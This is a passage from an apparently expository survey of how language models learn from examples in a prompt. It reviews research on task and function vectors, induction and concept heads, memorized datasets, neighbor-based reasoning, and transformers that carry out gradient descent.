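They ran the model on the prompt up to a middle layer and copied the vector at the last arrow. Then they gave the model a new prompt with no examples, only "Corn ->", and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with the copied one. The model could now answer "Yellow". They had used "Plum" as a dummy query in the first prompt so that the copied vector could not contain the answer for corn.

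Hendel and colleagues call the copied numbers a task vector. They tried 18 tasks, including translation, plurals, capitals and simple operations on letters, on seven open models with between 2.8 and 30 billion weights. With the vector in place of the examples, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples. With neither, they reached 10 to 20% of it. Another test combined examples of one task with a vector from a different task. When the examples showed "next letter" and the vector came from "change to upper case", the model performed the vector's task 77% of the time. When the two tasks were the past tense and the "-ing" form of verbs, it did so 95% of the time. So the model relies mainly on the vector even when the prompt contains examples.

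In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced where such a vector comes from. A transformer's attention is divided among many units called heads. For each head in GPT-J, the researchers recorded its average output on prompts that demonstrated a task correctly. They then ran the model on prompts whose example outputs had been shuffled, so that it could not work out the task, and replaced one head's output with that average. If the correct answer became more probable, the head must carry information about the task. The ten most influential of GPT-J's 448 heads were enough to construct the vector. Todd and colleagues call the sum of these heads' average outputs a function vector.

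Adding this vector to a prompt without examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. For Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of the examples' effect the vector reproduces. The vector also works in ordinary prose. After the words 'The word "x", means', GPT-J almost never continued with the opposite of x, but with the vector for antonyms it did so 55% of the time.

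This is perhaps the best evidence for retrieval, because one vector cannot hold a dictionary of antonyms. The opposites must come from the model's weights, and the vector only triggers the procedure that finds them. The vector also contains more than a list of likely answers. Todd and colleagues identified the words each function vector makes most likely, then built a substitute vector that favoured the same top 100 words. For antonyms, the original vector gave 48% accuracy and the substitute gave 5%.

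However, nearly all of the tasks were ones that a model would know from pretraining, so the experiments could hardly have found anything but known tasks. Hendel and colleagues describe the first stage, which turns the examples into a vector, as a "learning algorithm", and their method does not rule out that the vector holds the details of a rule the model has just inferred. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, the vector would summarize the examples rather than identify a stored task.

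Vectors may also be able to specify tasks that the model has not seen demonstrated. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "copy the last item of a list", added the one for "give the capital of the first item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The resulting vector should represent "give the capital of the last item". With it, the model got 60% of the answers right, compared with 32% when given a prompt with ten examples. When the same arithmetic was used for translating the last item into French, the model got only 6% right, compared with 45% with the prompt. Nobody has a rule for predicting which combinations of known tasks will work.

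### When the task representation forms

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested where in a prompt the task vector forms, mainly using three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. They wrote each example as a question and an answer, marked "Q:" and "A:". Vectors from the colon directly before the answer could carry the task to a new prompt, and did so better after more examples. On most tasks, vectors from the other punctuation and formatting tokens could hardly do it at all. If the model gradually became surer of the task, one might instead expect the vector to form early and improve steadily through the prompt.

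Those other positions still carried information about the task. A simple classifier could tell which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from almost any formatting token after the first full example. Li and colleagues conclude that the model stays sensitive to the kind of task throughout but builds a usable representation "just in time", when it has to answer. The classifier may have relied partly on differences in vocabulary between tasks, although it remained accurate on a subset that shared the same words.

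A single vector did not fully capture two counting tasks, in which the models counted either the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. The models improved with more examples, but even after 32 examples the vector recovered less than half of their accuracy. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) requires a task vector to come close to the accuracy that examples give, so by its standard none had formed. The vector also fell short on prompts that required several different operations in a row, because it usually carried only the first. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks depend on information spread over several tokens or layers. One vector thus works best for short, familiar tasks and may not be enough for a rule with intermediate steps.

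### Examples also bring memorized data to the surface

A model may retrieve specific data as well as a procedure, because its training data may have included the data set that the examples come from. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, tested GPT-4 on four public data sets that were in its training data. They cut each item in two, gave the model the first part and the item's label, and asked for the rest. They counted an item as memorized if GPT-4 reproduced the missing words exactly or almost exactly.

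Without examples, GPT-4 completed between 11% and 16.5% of the items, depending on the data set. It completed 18% to 63.5% with 25 or 50 other items from the same set in the prompt, and 24% to 75% with 100 or 200. The labels in the examples contributed little. Once there were 25 examples, naming the data set made no further difference, so the examples identified the source as well as its name did. This is close to the Bayesian account, except that the examples identify a particular data set instead of a task.

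Golchin and colleagues then measured GPT-4's accuracy on the classification tasks. On three of the data sets, accuracy and memorization rose together as they added examples, with correlations from 0.88 to 1.00. On the fourth, RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.30. The high correlations are less impressive than they seem, since each is based on just five prompt sizes, and any two things that grow with the number of examples will correlate strongly. GPT-4 was also more accurate on items it had memorized than on others, but those items may be easier or more widely copied. The study does establish that an improvement on a public data set cannot by itself show that a model learned anything from the examples, because the examples may have helped it recall the test.

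### Tasks absent from training

One objection is that models sometimes succeed at tasks that are very unlikely to have appeared in their training text. The Stanford AI Lab describes a test in which GPT-3 had to sort words into categories whose names had been swapped, so that a sport was labeled an animal and a vegetable was labeled a sport. GPT-3 did this almost perfectly, and here the pairing of words with labels in the examples did matter. Under the theory, GPT-3 could not have chosen this task if its prior probability were zero.

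The Lab replies that a concept may have several parts. A model could combine familiar operations, such as sorting words by category and swapping names, even if no training document did. This lets the theory account for new combinations but makes it harder to test. If known operations can combine freely, even "swap the digits and add 3" has some prior probability, and it is hard to name a task that a model could not do under this theory.

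Tong and colleagues offered a more precise reply in October 2026. They accept that a model cannot directly select a task with a prior of zero, however many examples it gets. But it may be able to complete the task in steps, if each step is a task that it knows and the examples show the intermediate results. Their bound on the total error adds up the errors of the *K* steps:

total error ≤ Σₖ (βₖ e^(−αₖN) + εₖ)

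Here *N* is the number of examples. The rate αₖ measures how clearly each example distinguishes step *k* from other known tasks, and βₖ accounts for anything that makes the step hard regardless of *N*, such as a low prior. The first term shrinks quickly as *N* grows. The second, εₖ, is the gap between the real model and an ideal Bayesian one, and more examples may not reduce it. An error at any one step is enough to make the final answer wrong.

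One test used small transformers trained on three operations: add 1, double, and subtract 3, all modulo 17, so that results wrap round to 0 after 16. Doing the three in order turns *x* into 2*x* − 1, a task not included in training. For *x* = 5, the steps give 6, 12 and 9. When the models had to give the final result directly, they put about 0.96 of their probability on wrong answers regardless of the number of examples, slightly worse than guessing evenly among the 17 numbers. When they went through the three known steps, the probability on wrong answers fell from 0.46 with one example to 0.008 with 64.

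A third condition makes the result more convincing. The models followed another three-step plan that also led to 2x − 1, but its first two steps, "add 2" and "double and subtract 2", had not appeared in training. The error stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Writing out steps therefore helped only when the models already knew the steps. Jiao and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by proof in March 2026, arguing that written-out reasoning lets a model combine subtasks it mastered in pretraining. Their proof concerns a one-layer network whose width grows exponentially with the length of the text, so it does not closely describe a real model.

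The theory of Tong and colleagues also covers instructions that pretraining never paired with the task. Suppose a user writes "×" in every example but gives sums as the outputs. The misleading symbol counts once against addition, while each new example counts in its favour. If the symbol divides the odds of addition by 1,000 and each example multiplies them by 4, five examples are enough to offset the symbol. If each example instead has its own misleading symbol, which divides the odds by 5, every additional example lowers the odds, because it still multiplies them by only 4. Tests with Qwen3-235B on three-digit sums roughly followed this pattern. The model's confidence in the correct digits stabilised as examples accumulated when all of them used "×", but still fluctuated after dozens of examples when each used a random choice of "×", "/" or "−".

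These results depend on the strong assumptions that the set of known tasks is finite and that the examples are enough to distinguish any two of them. An instruction with a probability of exactly zero under the right task would rule that task out, so Tong and colleagues also have to assume that the model extends its scores smoothly from familiar instructions to unfamiliar ones. They acknowledge that the training data do not determine the scores for unfamiliar instructions. They also note that nobody can verify a prior of zero for a real language model, because complete training corpora are seldom available.

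The theory's most important assumption for few-shot prompting is that the examples show every intermediate result, as in 14 -> 41 -> 44, so the model only has to identify each step. An ordinary few-shot prompt shows only 14 -> 44, and the model has to discover that there are two steps and what they are. Tong and colleagues set that problem aside, so their reply explains how known tasks can be combined into a new one, but not how GPT-3 worked out the mixed-up categories from inputs and outputs alone.

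## The view that the model copies patterns from the prompt

GPT-3 could have handled the mixed-up categories without combining any known tasks. If the prompt labels hockey an animal and the query is tennis, a model only has to find the most similar earlier item and repeat its label. According to the copying view, most few-shot prompting works roughly like this. One clear advantage of this view over the others is that researchers know exactly how a small transformer copies.

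### How an induction head works

Take the sequence A B C A, where each letter stands for a token. B followed A the first time, so a model that expects repetition should predict B. Attention alone doesn't make this easy. It compares the contents of positions, and the position of B at first contains nothing about A. Two attention heads in different layers solve the problem together:

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of B now also holds the information that A came before.
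2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second A, with these records. The record at B matches, so the head attends to B.
3. The head copies B forward, which makes B more probable as the next token.

Once the model has written B, the same steps lead to C, because the record at C shows that B came before it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the two heads together as an induction circuit. The circuit can reproduce a passage of any length by repeating these steps.

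The heads don't store a table of word pairs, so the procedure works for any A and B, including combinations that never occurred in training. Researchers use this to find induction heads. They give a model a series of *s* random tokens followed by the same series again, and compute a score for each head:

score = average over *i* of the attention from token *i* of the second series to token *i* + 1 of the first

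A head that always attends fully to the token that should come next scores 1. To count as an induction head, it must also make that token more probable.

For the earlier list of stock codes, the head has to match "valve" and the arrow after it together. The list ends with an arrow, and every code in it follows an arrow, so matching the arrow alone would point to K7, R2, B9 and T4 equally. Some induction heads can match both tokens because they match on several recent tokens.

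### The case that these heads drive in-context learning

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first described induction heads in transformers with only two layers. Their later paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), argued that such heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

They followed 34 transformers through training. Their measure of in-context learning was how much better a model predicts late tokens in a text than early ones. It uses the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

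in-context learning = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same short period. The models' predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* also changed in a way consistent with copying. The models became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously led to "Dursley".

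The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads cause the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. An induction circuit needs heads in two layers, and one-layer models never showed the sudden improvement. When they changed the architecture so that each position carried some information about the previous token, one-layer models showed it too, and deeper models showed it earlier. They also disabled individual heads and found that, in small attention-only models, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. They did not run this test on their large models, and they rated their evidence there as medium and correlational.

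To explain tasks beyond literal repetition, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that some heads make "fuzzy" matches. Such a head predicts B after A because something similar to A was earlier followed by something similar to B. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head repeated random tokens but also matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another head worked on lines that paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, with a different number for each of the four combinations. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination as the current one. This kind of matching would also solve the task with mixed-up categories. These few selected heads show that fuzzy copying exists, but not how much of in-context learning it explains.

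The results depend heavily on how in-context learning is measured. A model can get better at predicting the 500th token of a novel because names and phrases recur, which has little to do with following examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, therefore measured accuracy on few-shot prompts directly. In 12 models with up to 7 billion weights, they compared the effects of disabling induction heads and disabling the heads from which Todd and colleagues built their function vectors. Accuracy fell much further when the function-vector heads were disabled.

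Some heads are both induction heads and function-vector heads, and this overlap had made induction heads look more important than they were. When Yin and Steinhardt left the strongest function-vector heads in place, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion weights did about as much harm as disabling random heads. On the 2022 measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast in three more models.

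Models could still need induction heads to develop in-context learning. In the Pythia models, which have public copies saved throughout training, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the more complex one develop.

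### Copying words and copying meanings

A head that copies one token at a time is poorly suited to translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models have two kinds of induction head working in parallel. Token induction heads copy the next token, and concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word or name. The paper covers four open models, Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Pythia, each with about 7 or 8 billion weights.

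To find the concept heads, the researchers used words that consist of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contained random tokens, the word, and then the same random tokens again, so that "w" should come next. The researchers recorded each head's output at this point and inserted it into a prompt with a different first half, which gave the model nothing to copy. They then measured the probability of "ax", the token after next. A head that raises this probability must carry information about more than the next token. When the researchers repeated the test with random tokens in place of words, the largest effects were at most a third as big. The heads therefore seem to carry meaningful units and not just any run of tokens.

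The two kinds of head also attend to different parts of a word. When the next word is "windowpane", token heads attend to its first piece, "window", while concept heads attend to its last piece, where earlier research found that models gather information about the whole word.

The main experiment used vocabulary lists. Each prompt gave ten words and then a parallel list, for example of their English translations, which the model had to continue. Feucht and colleagues disabled one kind of head at a time, with these results for Llama 2:

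| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |

The model can still copy English words after either loss because it can copy them by spelling or by meaning. With 32 token heads disabled, however, Llama 2 paraphrased a whole sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly. "My comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", and the phrase "not without pleasure" disappeared. Llama 3, when given a Python loop to copy, replaced it with a more compact expression. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which people can understand what a written word means without access to its sound or spelling. For example, one patient read "canary" as "parrot".

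They also moved meanings between prompts. They recorded the outputs of Llama 2's concept heads while it translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, then inserted those outputs into a prompt that asked for a different word to be translated from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child", which shows that concept heads carry the meaning to be expressed. When they instead moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt to a German-to-Russian one, the model answered in English but kept the meaning of the German word, which shows that these heads carry what to do with the meaning.

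A later study supports the idea that concept heads operate on word meanings. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used these heads' weights to transform Llama 2's internal vectors. Sums such as "Athens − Greece + China" then gave the right word, in this case "Beijing", 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors.

The separation isn't perfect. Disabling token heads gave less clear results in Pythia, and the two routes were harder to tell apart for single-token words. In both Llama models, the strongest concept head was also the strongest function-vector head.

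All this stretches the meaning of "copying". The Chinese word for "child" did not appear in the prompt. The model copied the meaning but took the written form from its training, so even this simple translation is more than repetition. Antonyms are harder to describe as copying, because turning "hot" into "cold" changes the meaning. Concept heads are necessary for the antonym task, but some other part of the network has to supply the opposite, so the copying view must be combined with the retrieval view. Even together, the two views have trouble explaining the invented rule "swap the two digits and add 3", because a model can neither copy nor recall the answer.

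### Near and far examples in MIRAGE

A model that copies should succeed when the query resembles one of the examples and fail when it doesn't. In the simplest version, which *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) describes, the model estimates *f*(*x*) by finding the example input *xᵢ* closest to *x* and returning *f*(*xᵢ*). This works well for many classification tasks, where similar inputs usually share a label. It fails on the invented rule, and averaging the examples' outputs by similarity wouldn't help, because all three outputs are above the correct answer, 19.

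In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction on language models. They generated rules that transform short lists of digits. One rule turns [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. The rules draw on five operations: adding entries, copying an entry, multiplying an entry and adding a constant, filling places with a fixed value, and swapping entries. Each rule could also appear as an everyday problem such as trading goods, as a Python function, or as a change to a string of letters. Because a program generated everything, the researchers could choose how far the examples were from the query.

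They first asked whether models that answer correctly can also state the rule. With five examples and lists of three digits, all five models did better at answering:

| Model | Stated the rule (%) | Gave the right output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 68 |
| GPT-4 | 47 | 68 |
| Claude 3.5 | 44 | 79 |

When the researchers added examples one at a time, the models also usually gave the right output before they could state the rule. Li and colleagues conclude that language models are poor at reasoning from rules. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because using a rule and stating it are different skills. Most people speak their first language correctly but can't state its grammar. The models also weren't always better at using rules than stating them. On lists of eight digits, GPT-4 stated the rule 46% of the time and gave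 the right output 42% of the time.

The second experiment is more informative. Li and colleagues measured the distance between an example input *x* and the query *t* by the position where they differ most:

d(x, t) = the largest value of |xₖ − tₖ| over all positions *k*

The distance between [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7] is 1. In one version of the test, every example was within a distance of 1 from the query. In another, every example differed from the query by more than 1 in every position. The results for GPT-4o, with five examples and five entries per list, were:

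| Form of the task | Near examples (%) | Random examples (%) | Far examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of digits | 84 | 66 | 49 |
| Everyday problems | 52 | 36 | 23 |
| Python functions | 84 | 71 | 57 |
| Strings of letters | 63 | 46 | 36 |

Accuracy was 27 to 35 percentage points lower with far examples than with near ones. The same pattern held with three and eight examples, and the other models gave similar results. Li and colleagues call this neighbor-based reasoning.

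A drop of this size supports part of the copying view, but the remaining accuracy is evidence against the rest of it. GPT-4o still got about half the lists right when no example was close to the query in any position, which it could hardly have done by repeating an earlier output. Even a near example doesn't contain the answer. Under the rule above, [3, 3, 7] becomes [10, 10, 7], and a model that copied this output for [3, 4, 7] would be wrong. It has to account for the fact that raising the second input number by one raises each of the first two output numbers by one. So neighbor-based reasoning must involve adjusting an example, which requires inferring something about the rule, at least for small changes.

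GPT-4o often seems to have learned something true of one region of inputs but not the general rule. Li and colleagues tested whether near examples might simply make the whole rule easier to infer, since it is easy to see what each digit contributes when two inputs differ by only 1. They took prompts where GPT-4o had answered the original query correctly and gave it other queries under the same rule. It could get more than 90% right when the new query was within a distance of 1 from the original, but its accuracy could fall to about 50% over the full range of inputs. Arithmetic is unlikely to explain the difference, because most of the models could do the calculations almost perfectly when given them directly. When the near examples were more spread out, GPT-4o also succeeded on queries farther from the original.

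MIRAGE tested models from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers could not include o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, because of limited access. Later results on rule learning are mixed. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that some models match human accuracy at learning logical rules from examples. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), reasoning models did worse than other models at inferring hidden rules in four games. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested models on altered mathematical operations and found that most did better when given only the rule than a model did when given only 512 examples. The failures came from inferring the wrong rule, not from ignoring the examples.

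The claim that performance has little to do with knowing the rule now looks too strong. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which tests models on text games with hidden rules, reports a correlation of 0.54 between how well models state the rules and how efficiently they play, compared with 0.85 for people. Some of the models' success may still come from retrieving examples they have seen. These studies concern rule learning in general, so they don't show whether the gap between near and far examples is as large in current models.

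### Answers that appear nowhere in the prompt

The copying view is weakest at explaining correct outputs that don't appear in the prompt, such as "Lima" in the capitals example. A defender could reply that models must learn to repeat old answers before they can learn to produce new ones. Yin and Steinhardt speculated something similar, and the idea can be tested by training a model so that copying does little to lower its loss.

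In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion weights using a method called Hapax. Hapax leaves a token out of the weight adjustments if it and the token before it occurred together earlier in the passage, because an induction circuit could have predicted it. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the training signal. The model still received these tokens as input, but its predictions of them did not affect its weights.

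The method suppressed copying. After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model could continue a repeated series of random tokens 93.7% of the time, and the Hapax model only 13.3%. A third model, for which the researchers ignored the same number of tokens but chose them at random, scored 93.5%, so the reduced training signal alone didn't cause the drop. The Hapax model also didn't suddenly form many induction heads. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads at some point scored above 0.8 on the attention score for induction heads, peaking early in training and then declining. Only one head in the Hapax model ever scored above 0.8.

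Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that call for new outputs, including capitals and translation. Their average scores were similar, at 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for Hapax. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so an example can have the same answer as the query. When the researchers excluded such examples, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and Hapax scored 22.1%. This exclusion somewhat disadvantages the ordinary model, because every output it might copy is now wrong. But the first comparison alone shows that a model can learn to produce new answers from examples without first becoming good at copying.

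The method ignored only exact repetitions, so fuzzy copying could have survived. Şahin and colleagues also trained a version that ignored repetitions of similar tokens, which removed more than half of the training signal. This version usually did worse than the ordinary model on standard prompts, but with the shared outputs excluded, it did better on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two clearly differed. All of these models are small and have low scores, so larger ones could behave differently.

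Another approach is to build prompts in which copying and applying a rule give different answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, did so with made-up words and endings. A prompt of this kind looks like this:

```
red mip = mip-ka
blue tol = tol-su
old ren = ren-di
new fap = fap-lo
red old gad = gad-ka-di
red new hib = hib-ka-lo
blue old jun = jun-su-di
blue new wep =
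```

"Blue" adds "su" and "new" adds "lo", so the correct answer is "wep-su-lo", which isn't in the prompt. A model that copies the closest example, "blue old", writes "wep-su-di" instead. Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between. Size didn't determine which answer a model preferred. Pythia, with 12 billion weights, copied, while the much smaller and newer Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions.

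The copying models did take the query into account. When Yang and colleagues altered the internal representation of the requested word, the Pythia models switched to the matching combination if it was already in the prompt, but they rarely produced it if it was new.

The same researchers followed OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion weights, through its pretraining. At first, the ending in the closest example influenced its answer most. The requested word became the strongest influence somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens. The model chose the correct form more often than chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and wrote it without a list of options after about 3.6 trillion. For a long time, the model had learned each ending and could repeat the combinations it had been shown, but could not produce the missing one.

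Yang and colleagues trained a model with 360 million weights using a penalty on the heads that favored the copied ending. Those heads stopped attending to the ending, but the model still never wrote the correct form, which suggests that copying was not the only obstacle. They also trained a model with 1.7 billion weights further on text in which 3% of the documents defined made-up endings and then gave exercises in combining them. By the end, this model wrote the correct form almost every time. When they gave similar training to five larger models, the improvement did not carry over to other tests of combining known parts.

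## The view that the model runs a learning procedure on the examples

A model could also do what a statistician would do with the examples: fit a function to them and apply it to the query. Take this prompt:

```
1 -> 2
2 -> 4
3 ->
```

Suppose a prompt maps 1 to 2 and 2 to 4, then asks for the output for 3. Copying the output of the nearest example gives 4, averaging the two outputs gives 3, and fitting the line y = 2x gives 6. Any language model knows doubling from training, so this prompt can't show whether the model fitted the line or recalled it. To rule out recall, researchers study networks trained only on random functions.

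### Networks trained to fit random functions

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a small transformer with 9.5 million weights, using no text at all. Each training prompt came from a new linear function of 20 numbers:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The network met 32 million of these in training, with random coefficients and inputs, before the researchers tested it on new ones.

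The transformer was compared with least squares, the standard method of choosing the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors on the examples. Without noise, least squares recovers 20 unknown coefficients exactly from 20 examples. On a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Averaging the outputs of the nearest examples gave a much larger error.

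The network learned a procedure that works for new functions, at least within the family it trained on. Storing functions from training and picking the best match would not explain its accuracy. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best of the 32 million training functions would leave an error of about 0.2, more than 300 times the network's actual error. They also trained a network on only 10,000 functions, and it did nearly as well as the original, even though the best match would leave an error of about 0.5. To test for copying, they gave each of the 20 input numbers a fixed sign throughout the examples, while the query almost always had a different combination of signs. The error after 40 examples was still only 0.004.

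That procedure is not exactly least squares. Tripling the size of the inputs makes no difference to least squares, but it raised the model's error after 40 examples to 0.58.

They also trained transformers on three other families of functions:

| Family of functions | Examples | Transformer's error | Error of a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, but only 3 of the 20 inputs matter | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
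| Decision trees with four levels of yes-or-no tests | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost) |
| Small neural networks | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (training a similar network) |

Lasso is a version of least squares that favours coefficients of zero, and XGBoost is a popular program for fitting trees. The gap for decision trees is large partly because the transformer had already learned the general form of these trees in training. The trees use only the signs of the inputs, and XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when the researchers gave it the signs alone.

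*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes this kind of training as learning a learning algorithm from data. Training slowly adjusts the network's weights over millions of prompts. The trained network then quickly fits a function within a single prompt, using only its temporary activations.

### How one layer of attention can equal one step of gradient descent

Gradient descent offers one explanation of how a network with fixed weights could fit anything. Suppose the function has the form y = wx, with a single unknown *w*. Its error on *N* examples is

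L(w) = (1/2N) × Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

The slope of this error with respect to *w* is (1/N) × Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. Gradient descent moves *w* a short distance in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = w + s × Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ

Here *s* is the step size, which absorbs the factor 1/N. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting value of *w* = 0 and a step size of 0.1, the first sum is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, so *w* becomes 1 and the prediction for 3 is 3. At the second step the remaining errors are 1 and 2, the sum is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and *w* becomes 1.5, so the prediction is 4.5. Each further step halves the distance to *w* = 2. Least squares computes *w* = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ² = 10/5 = 2 directly and predicts 6.

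An attention layer can produce the same predictions, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). Starting from w = 0, the prediction for a query *x* after one step is

(s × Σ yᵢxᵢ) × x = s × Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

The left side describes gradient descent, which computes the new *w* and then applies it to the query. The right side describes attention, which compares each example's input with the query, weights the example's output by the result, and adds up the weighted outputs. With the numbers above, this is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. When the inputs are lists of numbers, the product xᵢx becomes a dot product, which attention already uses to compare two positions.

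The second step requires the errors that remain after the first. The first layer therefore also applies the same operation to the examples and subtracts from each output the part that w = 1 already explains, so the outputs 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. The second layer then computes 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 and adds it to the earlier 3.

| After layer | Outputs left to explain | Implied *w* | Prediction for 3 |
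|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

The network changes the data it is processing, which has the same effect on the prediction as changing *w* would, even though the network never stores *w*.

The construction simplifies real transformers in two ways. It uses linear attention, which omits the softmax, the step that turns relevance scores into positive weights adding up to 1. It also puts each input and its output together at one position, whereas in a real prompt they are separate tokens. An earlier layer can join them by copying, and something like this happened when von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separate tokens. The first layer became sensitive to neighbouring tokens, and the network's performance then jumped to that of one step of gradient descent. The two views are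 compatible in this setting, because copying prepares the data for the learning procedure.

### Which procedure trained networks arrive at

A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that such a proof does not show whether training finds them.

A single layer of linear attention does run a learning procedure on the examples. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on random linear problems, each with ten input variables and ten examples. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient descent step with the best step size. After a correction for scale, its weights were so close to weights constructed to perform that step that averaging the two sets left the error unchanged.

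The trained layer and gradient descent also failed in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. A fixed step size suits only a certain scale of input. If the two examples above were (3, 6) and (6, 12), a step of 0.1 would take *w* from 0 to 9, far past the correct value of 2. *Context Collapse* (2026) also reports a proof that the best weights for such a layer perform one step of preconditioned gradient descent, a version that rescales the step.

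In the experiments by von Oswald and colleagues, networks with two and five layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a second-order method, which also takes account of how quickly the slope changes, rather than gradient descent. In the example with (1, 2) and (2, 4), that means dividing the sum of 10 by Σxᵢ² = 5, which takes *w* from 0 to 2 in one step.

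Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared trained transformers with several textbook methods. They first constructed transformer weights that carry out gradient descent and ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. With a penalty of 1, ridge regression on the two examples gives w = 10/(5 + 1) ≈ 1.67 and predicts 5. They then trained transformers of different depths on linear functions of eight inputs. One-layer networks came closest to a single gradient step, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

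The most informative prompts had fewer than eight examples, so infinitely many linear functions fit them perfectly. Least squares conventionally gives the function with the smallest coefficients, and a 16-layer network's predictions matched that function. When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the network behaved like ridge regression with exactly the penalty that is optimal under Bayesian statistics for that amount of noise. Bayesian inference and learning procedures therefore overlap in trained networks too, though here the inference covers an infinite family of functions, most of them absent from training, rather than a short list of known tasks.

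Two methods can give the same answers by different steps, so Akyürek and colleagues also looked inside the network. They trained probes, which are small networks that predict a given quantity from the internal vectors. The probes could recover Σxᵢyᵢ, which is 10 in the example, starting at about layer 7, and the fitted coefficients starting at about layer 12. This order is expected if the network computes the coefficients from Σxᵢyᵢ. Probes did much worse on a network trained with one fixed function, since that network had nothing to fit. But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

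Few real prompts ask for a linear function, but the method can also fit some nonlinear ones. If earlier layers transform each input separately, attention can fit a linear function of the transformed inputs, and von Oswald and colleagues trained a network that learned sine waves in this way. For the invented rule "swap the two digits and add 3", a straight line fitted to the three examples gives about 42 for the query 61. If the earlier layers have split each number into its digits, the rule is linear in those digits, and the fit gives the correct answer, 19. A learning procedure could therefore solve a task that neither copying nor recall can solve, provided that the model has learned the right features in pretraining.

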